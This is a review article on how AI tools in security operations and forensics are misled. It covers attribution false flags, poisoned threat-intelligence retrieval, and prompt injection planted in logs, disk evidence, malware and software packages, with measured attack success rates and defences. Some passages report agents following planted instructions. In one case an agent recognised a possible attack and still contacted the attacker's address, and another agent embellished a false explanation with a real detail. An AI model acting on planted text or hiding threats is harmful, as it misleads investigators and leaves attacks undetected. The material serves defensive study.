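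Vasan and colleagues' counts imply that even the newer models lacked enough evidence for 28–41% of the techniques they named, depending on the model. The models also found only 25–31% of the 1,472 indicators in the records. They tended to report items that looked malicious and overlook those with ordinary names, such as files in the folders of legitimate software. All three missed masquerading, the technique of making something malicious look legitimate, which appeared in 21 of the records. Attackers choose their own file names, so they can exploit this weakness without knowing anything about the AI.

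### False flags

A false flag is an attack designed to look like someone else's work. In a well-known case in February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Security companies found different clues pointing to North Korea, China and Russia.

Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a little-known record of the tools used to build them. The one in the Olympic malware seemed an especially strong clue because it exactly matched the header in a program from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky at first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. Then they noticed that other details didn't fit, and that the rest of the malware could not have been built with the tools listed in the header. The attackers had copied the header from Lazarus's program. In 2020, US prosecutors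 charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

This false flag exploited a spurious correlation. The header had previously appeared only in Lazarus's programs, so it looked like the group's signature, but anyone with a copy of one of those programs could reproduce it. Meng and colleagues count deliberately reused indicators as a type of failure, and report a share of 2.8% for general models and 0.9% for security models. Those figures depend on how many test cases contained such an indicator, so they don't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed.

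GPT-5 did best at detecting false flags in the study, with an F1 of 0.679, just ahead of a Llama model at 0.672. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.501 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.486. Among the security models, DeepHat scored highest at 0.582 and Lily lowest at 0.286. By contrast, GPT-5 was right 89% of the time when linking attacks to known groups.

Even GPT-5's F1 of 0.679 may be less impressive than it sounds. If half the cases were false flags, a tool that called every case a false flag would have an F1 of 0.667 (50% precision and 100% recall). If fewer were false flags, that tool would score lower and GPT-5's result would mean more.

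Meng and colleagues also tried to make the models rely on better evidence. Their method changes details that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as the date or the victim's industry, and asks the model again. The consistency score is the fraction of altered versions that produce the original answer. If changing the date makes the model name a different group, the first answer probably rested on the wrong evidence. The method can also combine the answers from all the versions into a final one.

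This raised GPT-5's false-flag score from 0.679 to 0.767. Mixtral, an older open model, gained the most, rising from 0.459 to 0.574. But the method treats the attacker's tools and techniques as the reliable part of the evidence, so it leaves them unchanged, even though a careful false flag imitates them. Changing the date would not have exposed the copied header in the Olympic malware, which Kaspersky's researchers detected by checking whether the header was consistent with the rest of the program.

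A second set of defences was more specific. For example, the tool gives less weight to indicators that many campaigns share, and the model must quote evidence for each group it names. The table shows how often general models failed with these defences, used separately or together.

| Failure | No defence | Better document selection | Stricter reasoning rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing old and recent information | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
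| Reading too much into incidental details | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Trusting deliberately reused indicators | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misjudging new kinds of attack | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Outdated information mostly comes from the documents the model receives, so selecting them better helps a lot. Misleading clues can appear even in good documents, where the reasoning rules matter more. However, Meng and colleagues designed the defences after studying these same kinds of failure, and no attacker tried to get around them, so results on new cases would probably be worse.

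Imitating another group may be getting easier. For *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told agents using Claude Opus 4.6 to attack test networks in the style of five known groups, including Lazarus. The instructions came from the groups' public ATT&CK pages, which defenders also use to recognise them. In the ten experiments on a simulated company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used appeared on the imitated group's page.

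Balassone and colleagues, whose lead authors work for a security vendor, conclude that attribution based on techniques no longer works, but their result doesn't quite establish that. Many groups share common techniques, so an 80% match with one group might also match several others well. A stronger test would be to give analysts or AI tools the evidence and see which group they name.

Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, are more optimistic. They gave ChatGPT evidence from a 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government, and it found strong signs of the Russian group responsible, Ember Bear, and some overlap with another Russian group. They conclude that AI can solve attribution with the right training. But they tested only one attack, its attribution was already public, and the model did best when given additional intelligence. The test shows that a model can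 reach a known answer with good information, but not that it can identify an attacker who plants false evidence.

### How a planted report reaches the model

An attacker can also plant evidence in the threat intelligence itself, without touching the victim's network. New vulnerabilities and attacks appear every day, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Many tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents and give the model the closest matches. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) points out that the accuracy of the answer then depends on those documents as well as the model.

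Some of those documents come from public blogs and free feeds, where almost anyone can publish. Suppose an attacker registers a domain for a future campaign and publishes a technical-looking article saying the domain belongs to a harmless service. A feed collects the article, and the security tool stores it. Weeks later the attack begins, and an agent searches for the domain. The planted article is the best match, and perhaps the only one, because nobody else has had a reason to write about the domain.

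Convincing fake threat reports aren't hard to write. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment with GPT-2, which writes far worse than today's models. Researchers trained it to write false threat reports, and software that extracts facts from threat reports added the false claims to a database. The database then returned wrong attributions and profiles that matched no real attacker. Ten professional threat hunters, a small sample, also read a mix of fake and authentic reports and judged both to be genuine at similar rates.

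An attacker may be able to mislead a model by adding a single false sentence to an existing report. Qian took 45 answers that models had given with high confidence and added one sentence to each source report, attributing the attack to the wrong group or otherwise misstating a connection. This changed the answer in 95.6–100% of cases. In another version, the added sentence mentioned a made-up vulnerability and described it as unrelated, but the models still linked it to the attack in up to 26.7% of cases.

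The task partly explains the first result, because the models had to extract what a report said and the report now contained a false statement. A person who had only that report might also repeat the false statement, although a careful reader would probably notice if it contradicted the rest. The second result is harder to excuse, because the correct answer was in the sentence itself.

Qian also asked each model the same question five times and measured how often each answer recurred. This helped with ordinary errors. For example, half of the group names that DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated most consistently were correct, compared with about a third overall. But it didn't protect against the false sentences, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time it reads the same false claim.

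### Can a tool judge the source instead?

A fake report can look just like a real one, so another approach is to check where the information came from. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports often don't link to each other, so the model Gemma 2 27B compares pairs of documents on similar subjects. If a newer document appears to continue the discussion in an older one, AuthRank adds a link from the newer to the older, with a strength between 0 and 1.

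Each of the n documents in the collection gets a basic score of 0.15/n, plus 0.85 times the sum of the scores that other documents pass to it. A document divides its score among the documents it links to, giving more to those with stronger links. AuthRank then lowers the scores of old documents, adds credit for authors whose earlier work scored well, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. When someone asks a question, the tool finds twice as many relevant documents as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

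Jia and colleagues first tested this on MS MARCO, a collection of general questions and answers, with one to five false documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. MS MARCO doesn't include authors or dates, so the test covered only the links.

The threat intelligence test was much smaller, with about 300 excerpts and five questions. For each question, the researchers added ten false excerpts, some claiming that the Russian group Cozy Bear was Chinese. The tool answered four questions correctly. For those four, the best genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and no false excerpt scored above 0.33. For the fifth, the search returned only false excerpts, all with low scores, and the tool declined to answer.

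All five questions concerned well-known groups, so a model might have answered them from its training data. The researchers also tested the harder case of an article planted before an attack. Without AuthRank, the tool repeated the article's false claim that the attacker's domain was harmless. With AuthRank, it replied that it didn't know, because the article's score was only 0.05. That answer is much safer, unless the agent takes it as a reason to close the alert, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did with empty searches.

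AuthRank's biggest drawback is that a genuine warning about a new attack looks much like a planted article. Nobody has built on the warning yet, and its author may be unknown, so it gets a low score just when it would be most useful. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports.

A source with a high score can also be wrong. If a respected company names the wrong group and others repeat the claim, their reports link to the original and raise its score. A criminal who takes over a trusted author's account would inherit that author's credibility. In two of the four correct answers, the top source was Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit.

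Finally, the attackers in these tests didn't know that AuthRank existed. An attacker who did could publish a series of accurate articles to build a reputation, or create several sites that support each other's claims. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small set of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree, but haven't tested either idea.

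## Can text in logs and files give the AI orders?

Besides believing false reports like those in the previous section, a model may obey instructions planted in text it was only supposed to read. An attacker could use such instructions to make the model label an attack harmless, leave something out of a summary, or send investigators to the wrong computer.

### Why a model can mistake data for an order

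A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. In a SOC, that sequence might contain the vendor's instructions, then the analyst's question, then fifty log entries. Markers usually show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the vendor and the analyst more weight than the logs. But the model's design doesn't enforce this learned priority, so a sentence in a log entry can still affect the answer as an instruction would.

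SQL injection is a similar problem for databases. A visitor types a database command into a form that expects something like a name, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models have no equivalent. Safeguards make a model less likely to follow instructions in its data, but they can't rule it out.

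It can also be unclear whether a piece of text is data or an order. For example, a suspect's computer might contain a note saying that someone has checked a certain file and found it irrelevant. A human examiner would treat the note as a claim to verify, but a model might treat it as an order to skip the file. Breitinger and colleagues argue that a defender can't tell from the note alone how a model will interpret it.

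Security logs make the problem worse because they deliver the attacker's text automatically. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page has to hope that an AI visits it. To reach an AI in a SOC, the attacker only has to send a request to a public server, which logs text from the request even if it fails. Blocking the request may not help. At the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Tenet showed that a web firewall can block a request and still log text from it, which an AI agent later reads, SC Media reported.

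The SOC has to keep recording this text because it is often the best evidence of the attack. For example, an SQL injection attempt may be visible only in the text the visitor sent.

### Which kinds of planted text work?

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label a log entry, summarise it or recommend a response. For each of these three tasks, the researchers generated 200 artificial entries, 120 from attacks and 80 harmless. In each attack entry, they planted text in a field that an outsider could control.

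They tried four kinds of text. Direct overrides told the model to disregard its instructions. False claims of authority said that someone on the security team had already cleared the activity. Text with imitated structure copied the layout around the log, so that the log seemed to end and a verdict that the activity was harmless seemed to follow. Disguised commands were overrides that looked like encoded data.

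Direct overrides never made GPT-4o-mini label an attack harmless, even with no defence in place, but they did corrupt 7% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Disguised commands had no effect on any task. False authority made the model label 82 of the 120 attacks (68%) harmless, and imitated structure did the same for 17%.

Pandey and Bhujang think direct overrides fail because developers train models to resist this well-known trick. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overrides hidden in malware changed none of 35 verdicts, but a false cover story, a form of planted evidence, changed 30. A SOC that tests its tool only with direct overrides could therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is safe.

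Pandey and Bhujang report no results for attack entries without planted text, but the disguised commands serve as a control. GPT-4o-mini recognised all of the attacks when the planted text was a disguised command, so its failures with false authority almost certainly came from the planted text rather than from an inability to recognise the attacks.

### Why summaries were the most exposed

With no defence, imitated structure corrupted 96% of summaries, compared with 17% of labels and 39% of recommendations. In one case, GPT-4o-mini described an obvious SQL injection attempt in a log entry as routine traffic.

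Writing a summary involves more choices than assigning a label, including which facts to emphasize, what to leave out and how serious to make the event sound. Planted text can influence any of these choices. The summaries corrupted by imitated structure left out the attack, played it down or implied that nobody needed to act. None included an explicit "harmless" label, so a monitoring system that looked only for explicit labels would have missed all of them.

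Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A label counted as corrupted only if the model called an attack harmless, while a summary could count as corrupted for several reasons. But disguised commands corrupted no summaries under the same rules, so the scoring alone can't explain a 96% corruption rate.

This is awkward for SOCs, which might otherwise treat summarising as the safest job to give a model.

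### How much did the defences help?

Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. The simplest wraps each field in a label and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The other two build on this. One also filters out suspicious phrases before the model sees them, and the other also restricts the model's answer to a few permitted labels or ready-made sentences.

The table shows how often planted text succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. The last row also includes direct overrides and disguised commands.

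| Task and planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
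| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all attacks and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The average success rates make all the set-ups look safer than they are, because half of the attacks rarely or never worked and a real attacker would choose one that does. The average for false authority and imitated structure alone falls from 50.5% with no defence to 22.5% with the phrase filter and 23.5% with fixed answers. Fixed answers have the best overall average only because they do better against direct overrides, which should concern a SOC least.

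No defence was best at everything. Labelling the fields cut false authority from 68% to 15% when the model had to label entries, but barely protected summaries. Adding fixed answers raised the 15% to 33%, an increase that chance would not easily explain. Fixed answers don't stop the model from reading the false claim first, and they may push an uncertain model towards the wrong option. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the phrase filter and fixed answers together.

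These figures come from one small, old model reading artificial logs, so they are weak evidence of how often a current tool would fail. Real logs may cut off or reformat the planted text, which could help either the attacker or the defender. The attacker also couldn't see the model's answers and try again, and the model couldn't search for more evidence.

The study shows how quickly such figures go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang also used earlier research to build a simple simulation of an AI analyst. It predicted that direct overrides would make the analyst label 92% of attacks harmless, but the real figure for GPT-4o-mini was zero.

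### Why the analyst's request matters

SOC tools usually summarise several logs at once, so a planted instruction competes with other text. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 tests of a log summariser that used retrieval-augmented generation. The planted text was meant to make the summary give the attacker's email address as the place to report the incident.

The table shows average success against five small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Mini. The "disguised" entry wrapped the instruction in security language that resembled the analyst's question.

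| Logs in the collection | One planted entry | Several copies | One disguised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

In two of the zero results, the search never gave the planted entry to the model, so they don't show whether the model would have ignored it. In the other two, the model received the entry every time and ignored it. Repeating the instruction made it less effective in the smallest collection, perhaps because several identical entries look more like noise.

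A large number of logs seems to offer some protection, but SOCs can't rely on it. An analyst who asks about one address over ten minutes may get only a few entries, and many of them may come from the attacker. The average attack success rate also differed between models, at 26.4% against Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.4% against Phi-3 Mini. A model can ignore a planted instruction because it is bad at following instructions, so the lower rate doesn't show that Phi-3 Mini is the better analyst.

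The analyst's wording can matter more than the choice of model. At Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* demonstrated, in a laboratory test, an attack on an AI agent that investigates hacked computers. Text planted in the settings of a scheduled task on a hacked Windows machine combined imitated structure with false authority to make the agent report that it had found no threat.

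Nakajima tried four versions of the analyst's request, running each one 50 times on every model. The most formal version listed the steps to follow and warning signs to look for, and required a fixed format for the answer. The most casual version asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression.

| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
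| Formal, with a fixed format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

With the same planted text, Qwen3-235B went from never hiding the threat to almost always hiding it. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the most casual request every time, so casual wording alone can't explain the change.

Nakajima credits the fixed format and the clear objective, but the test doesn't separate the two. The planted instruction was to write a particular sentence, and the fixed format had no obvious place for one. An attacker who expected that format might do better, and Pandey and Bhujang's results show that fixed answers alone don't solve the problem. A formal request is still easy to try, and vendors could build it into the tool so that safety doesn't depend on how an analyst phrases a question.

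### Summaries that name the wrong computer

Planted instructions can also make an AI tool misreport the details of a real event. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations by SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. The planted text was in the logs of a web server, a remote-login service and Windows. Each time, the AI summary replaced the attacker's address with a false one and didn't mention the change. The tests are proofs of concept with no success rates, and LevelBlue withheld the names of the models.

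The Windows demonstration used failed logins, which anyone who can reach the login service can cause. The altered summary named a payroll computer as the source, so an analyst might spend the next hour investigating the wrong machine while the attack continued elsewhere.

Windows recorded 120 characters in the user name field and another 120 in the domain field. This left more room for planted text than the researcher had expected from the 20-character user name limit in Windows documentation. SpiderLabs told Microsoft about this, and LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* reports that Microsoft decided it didn't meet the threshold for immediate servicing.

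That decision concerned the length of fields in a Windows log, so it doesn't show that Microsoft dismissed a flaw in one of its AI products. It is also fairly easy to defend, because the weakness is in the tool that reads the logs. A shorter limit would leave less room for instructions, but it could also cut off evidence, and attackers could still use web logs.

Ordinary software would have caught all three altered summaries by comparing the source address in each one with the address the system records in a separate field. This check works for names, times and addresses, but it can't detect a summary that plays down an attack or leaves it out.

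All these tests used artificial or simplified set-ups. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at DEF CON 34, examined what happens in a working company's SIEM. The study recorded which fields an attacker controls, which of them survive the SIEM's processing, and whether text in them can steer the agents that read the data. The published abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much of this risk reaches real SOCs.

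### When the examiner and the model see different things

After an intrusion or an arrest, investigators may examine a whole disk. An outsider controls only some fields in a company's logs, but a suspect may have written or arranged almost everything on a seized computer. Breitinger and colleagues studied what happens when an AI helps examine that evidence.

They describe three readers: the software that extracts the data, the human examiner and the model. A "perception gap" arises when one reader detects something that another misses. The table gives examples for software that extracts text but can't read words in pictures, an examiner who looks at documents as they appear on screen, and a model that receives only text.

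| Where the words are | Extraction software | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in a document | Sees them | Sees them | Sees them |
| White text on a white page | Sees them | Misses them | Sees them |
| Hidden details stored with a photo | Sees them | Usually misses them | Sees them if the software passes them on |
| Words inside a picture | Misses them | Sees them | Misses them |

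White text on a white page is the most worrying case because the model reads an instruction that the examiner can't see on screen, however carefully they review the document. The examiner would have to check the extracted text that the model received.

Breitinger and colleagues then ran three demonstrations using the model Gemma 4 12B and Autopsy, a common forensic program. They planted each note as plain text in an ordinary file, without hiding it.

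In the first demonstration, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses, which stood in for incriminating pictures. A note contained a claim that an automated classifier had identified the animals as triceratops, and an instruction to drop the old label. When the examiner asked the model for pictures classified as rhinos, the answer was that there were none. The answer did mention the note, so an attentive examiner could have opened the photographs and found the mistake.

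The model could not do the same, because the connection to Autopsy delivered every file as text. When the researchers let Gemma 4 12B see the pictures, it identified the note as contradicting them. The same change did not fix the problem for the other model they tried. They did not test any of their other proposed defences.

One of the other two notes made the agent write a false warning that the disk was damaged and its data unreliable, and save it to the examiner's computer. The other made the agent contact a web address chosen by the attacker, which could alert a suspect that the examination had begun. Both actions required permissions that the examiner had added to the basic set-up.

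The model's reasoning in the last case shows that it considered whether the note was an attack, then contacted the address anyway. A defence that relies on the model noticing an attack would therefore have failed here.

Each of the three demonstrations was a single run, so their success doesn't show how often the attacks work. In further tests, at least one of the attacks also worked on Gemma 4 26B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.8 27B and gpt-oss-20b. But many attempts failed because the agent never found or opened the planted file, and the attacks worked less often on larger models. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that for an attack to work, the model must be capable enough to find the note but too weak to recognise the deception.

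Better models may not solve the problem, because they will also find more of the planted files. The study tested only models small enough to run on a local machine, not the large commercial ones. A vendor of commercial tools may ship the same standing instructions to every customer, so a suspect could study the product in advance and rehearse attacks until one works.

### Checks before and after the model

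Input-side defences try to make planted instructions harmless before the model acts on them, most commonly by marking text as untrusted. Breitinger and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which marking cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, a far better result than labelled fields achieved in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Results depend on the model, the attack and the marking method, and an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

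Some filters look for suspicious wording. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) examines defences for AI agents that work out what a program does from its compiled file. The researchers tested a filter based on text patterns and a trained classifier on 20 programs and found ways past both, according to Santos-Grueiro's *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026). A filter also has to avoid deleting evidence, since logs of real attacks contain a lot of suspicious wording.

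Santos-Grueiro tested a stronger defence that works after the model has answered. He planted text in 20 programs and gave them to two models, making 40 cases. With no defence, the models proposed the attacker's unsafe action in 35 cases. When the tool presented the planted text purely as data, they still proposed it in 15. A permission check outside the model then blocked all 15, and it allowed all 40 legitimate requests that analysts had made for comparison.

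The check works because it depends only on whether the analyst authorised the action, so it never has to interpret the planted text. Similarly, a parameterised query prevents a database from running a website visitor's input as a command.

No such simple rule can protect the agent's conclusions. Software can block an agent from deleting a file, but it can't prevent the agent from misjudging whether a login was suspicious. Nakajima found the same limit in his tests. Restricting the agent's permissions would stop it from running harmful commands but not from hiding a threat. Breitinger and colleagues also note that permissions did not prevent the false answer about the photographs.

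Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the specific fields that support any "harmless" verdict, and not letting it recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence. In the web-server example, the tool could then send a person any "harmless" verdict based on the visitor's own words rather than on fields the server filled in. None of these studies tested that rule. It would also fail against an attacker who made the server's fields look harmless, for example by connecting from an ordinary address.

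### Have attackers tried this?

Attackers have tried to give AI tools orders through planted text since at least 2025, but no public case shows that this got an attack past a working SOC.

| Case | What the planted text tried to do | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| "Skynet" malware, June 2025 | Make an AI report that it found no malware | Failed on OpenAI o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| macOS.Gaslight malware, mid-2026 | Make an AI abandon or refuse the analysis | No test reported |
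| Hades software packages, June 2026 | Make AI scanners report the package clean, or refuse to read it | No measured success |

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the earliest of these. Someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program with a direct override in it to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning files. Check Point Research tried the program on two models, and both continued their analysis. The program looked half finished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the override.

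Attempts a year later were more sophisticated. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs. The researchers link it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures, laid out like the text that an AI triage tool might place around its data. The messages are apparently meant to make the tool treat its own session as broken and stop before reaching a verdict.

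Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that in the Hades case, attackers compromised 37 files in 19 packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software that developers download and build into their own programs. The attackers scrambled the malicious code and put a block of readable text before it. According to StepSecurity, the text contained instructions for any AI scanner to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.

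Some Hades files were instead designed to make the scanner refuse to analyse them. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, they contained text about weapons that might trigger a model's safety rules before it reached the malicious code. The headline says the prompts trick scanners, but the article says only that they might. SentinelLABS mentions that leaked code from the wider Shai-Hulud campaign included a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.

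Making a model refuse may be easier than making it report something false, since developers train models to refuse some requests. In the server investigations described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt to investigate one infected machine, though the attacker is not known to have tried to cause this. Zscaler advises that a scanner that refuses to analyse a file should escalate it and never clear it. The same rule makes sense for an agent that crashes, times out or reports a failed session. It would remove most of the benefit that the Gaslight messages seem designed to produce.

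In all these cases, the attackers put the text in programs or software packages. None used logs or phishing emails, even though the laboratory results suggest that logs would be an easy route. Attackers may not have tried either yet, or defenders may not have noticed such attempts.

Publicly known cases are probably skewed towards failed attempts. Researchers can study Skynet and Gaslight because someone found them, but a planted instruction that works may leave only a closed alert with a sensible explanation. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson altered one piece of evidence at a time for a triage agent and found that a single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict while the reasoning stayed coherent. The abstract doesn't name the model or give a success rate. Wilson recommends that SOCs start by monitoring the alerts their agents close silently,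 because a person at least sees the mistake when an agent escalates unnecessarily.

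## Can false or missing evidence mislead the AI without any orders?

A model that ignores every instruction in its data can still be misled by a false statement there. In the web-server example, the intruder could use software that identifies itself to the server as a well-known security scanner. The log would then contain a false statement about the visitor but no command. An agent that accepts the statement may close the alert, reasoning sensibly that companies run such scanners on their own websites and that scanners cause errors.

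A filter that looks for commands will find nothing in that log. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of DataSentinel, a detector that checks whether suspicious text makes a model abandon a test instruction. A false fact contains no competing instruction, so the detector will probably miss it. Missing evidence is even harder to filter because there is no text to examine.

### A false explanation in the logs

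The most thorough test comes from AIOps (AI for IT operations), a neighbouring field in which many companies use AI agents to keep their online services running. An agent receives an alert that something is failing, searches the telemetry for the cause, and proposes or carries out a repair. A SOC agent works in much the same way but looks for intruders instead of faults.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could steer these agents into harmful repairs. The attacker could use only the public side of an application and knew nothing about the agent behind it. The attacker sent requests that caused errors, and the application logged some of the text from those requests. In that text, the attacker gave a false cause for the errors and recommended a matching repair that would weaken the system. The errors also triggered the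 alert that started the agent's investigation.

The study used three test applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to propose one of three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted source of software, returning to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times and counted an attack as successful when the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's.

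The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials (96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1). It worked least often, at 82%, on a hotel-booking application that garbled the planted text by recording only the web addresses visitors requested. The attack also succeeded in 11 of 15 trials in which GPT-4.1 agents inspected the systems on a schedule, without any alert.

In one run, the GPT-4o agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the false explanation. A person who checked that detail would have found it correct and might then have trusted the rest of the report.

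Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten stock planted instructions on a GPT-4o agent, in the set-up where the main attack worked best, and none succeeded. The agent recognised about half of the attempts as malicious. But security filters missed most of the false explanations. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel flagged 15%.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the stock instructions were generic while the false explanations fitted the application. They also recommended an action, so they fall between planted evidence and planted instructions.

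The agent's task was also unusual because nothing was wrong with the applications, so there were no traces of a real fault to contradict the false one. The agent should have concluded that someone was sending bad requests. An engineer would probably have wondered why repair advice appeared where a user name should be, and GPT-4.1 noticed such oddities more often than GPT-4o did. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the attack would work on the models of late 2026.

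### Removing the outsider's text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes live, AIOpsShield sends a marker through every public input it can find and records which telemetry fields the marker reaches. When the agent later reads one of those fields, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still recognise that one user appears in several records.

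AIOpsShield blocked every attack when the researchers repeated their trials, and it did little harm to ordinary work. A GPT-4.1 agent completed 18 of 36 test runs on real faults without it and 17 with it. AIOpsShield can still fail if the set-up misses a field or if a log has no regular structure, and it does not protect against false information from other sources, such as a compromised tool.

AIOpsShield would be a bigger problem for a SOC because it hides text written by outsiders. Such text rarely helps to repair a faulty application, but a SOC needs it as evidence. In the web-server example, AIOpsShield would hide the page names that reveal a search for hidden pages, but not the number and timing of the errors, which the intruder also controls. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI tools in SOCs, but they tested neither the attack nor the defence there.

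A SOC could instead keep the text and track where it came from. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) propose this for cloud logs in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*. Their investigation agent links events using only the fields the cloud provider fills in, never text the visitor supplies. They have not implemented the rest of their proposed protection, which includes marking the visitor's text as untrusted.

Such labels have to come from the software around the model, because an attacker can also plant text that names a false source. They must also survive whenever the agent condenses its notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study of agents' long-term memory in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust its source. In a SOC, "the visitor's software identified itself as a scanner" could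 become "the visitor was a scanner" by the time the agent writes its report.

### Why did false comments fail to fool code reviewers?

False claims don't always mislead the AI. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 short pieces of code, each with one known security flaw. Thornton compared how often the models found the flaws with and without comments, which are notes that explain code to people and don't affect how it runs. Some comments said, for example, that a security team had audited and approved the code.

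| Model | Flaws found in bare code | Flaws found with false comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With the comments, the five commercial models missed 14 flaws that they had found without them, but they also found 13 that they had missed before. More elaborate comments, such as detailed records of invented security reviews, worked no better on a subset of 30 samples.

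The study could have missed a small effect, such as a drop of two or three percentage points, because it used only 100 samples and ran each one once. It also scored reviews by keyword, so a review that mentioned a flaw but accepted the comment's excuse for it might have counted as a success. Some of the comments told the reviewer not to report the flaw, so the study did not test planted evidence alone. But none of this could hide an effect close to the 90% in the AIOps study.

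Model quality explains only part of the difference. The small model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B missed nearly half of the flaws in code without the comments, yet adding them didn't make it any worse.

A more likely explanation is that the code reviewers could see evidence that contradicted the claim. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the flaw is visible in the code, regardless of who approved it. Thornton suggests that models also learn to doubt comments in training, because real comments often disagree with the code around them. The AIOps agents had no such evidence and had to name a cause, which the planted text supplied.

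This matters for SOCs because many false claims about security events would change the verdict if they were true. An audit doesn't remove a flaw from code, but permission does turn an attack into a legitimate test, and the log looks the same either way. That may be why false claims of permission so often misled GPT-4o-mini when it labelled log entries, although it is also a weak model. To check such a claim, an agent has to look outside the log, for instance in the company's list of approved tests.

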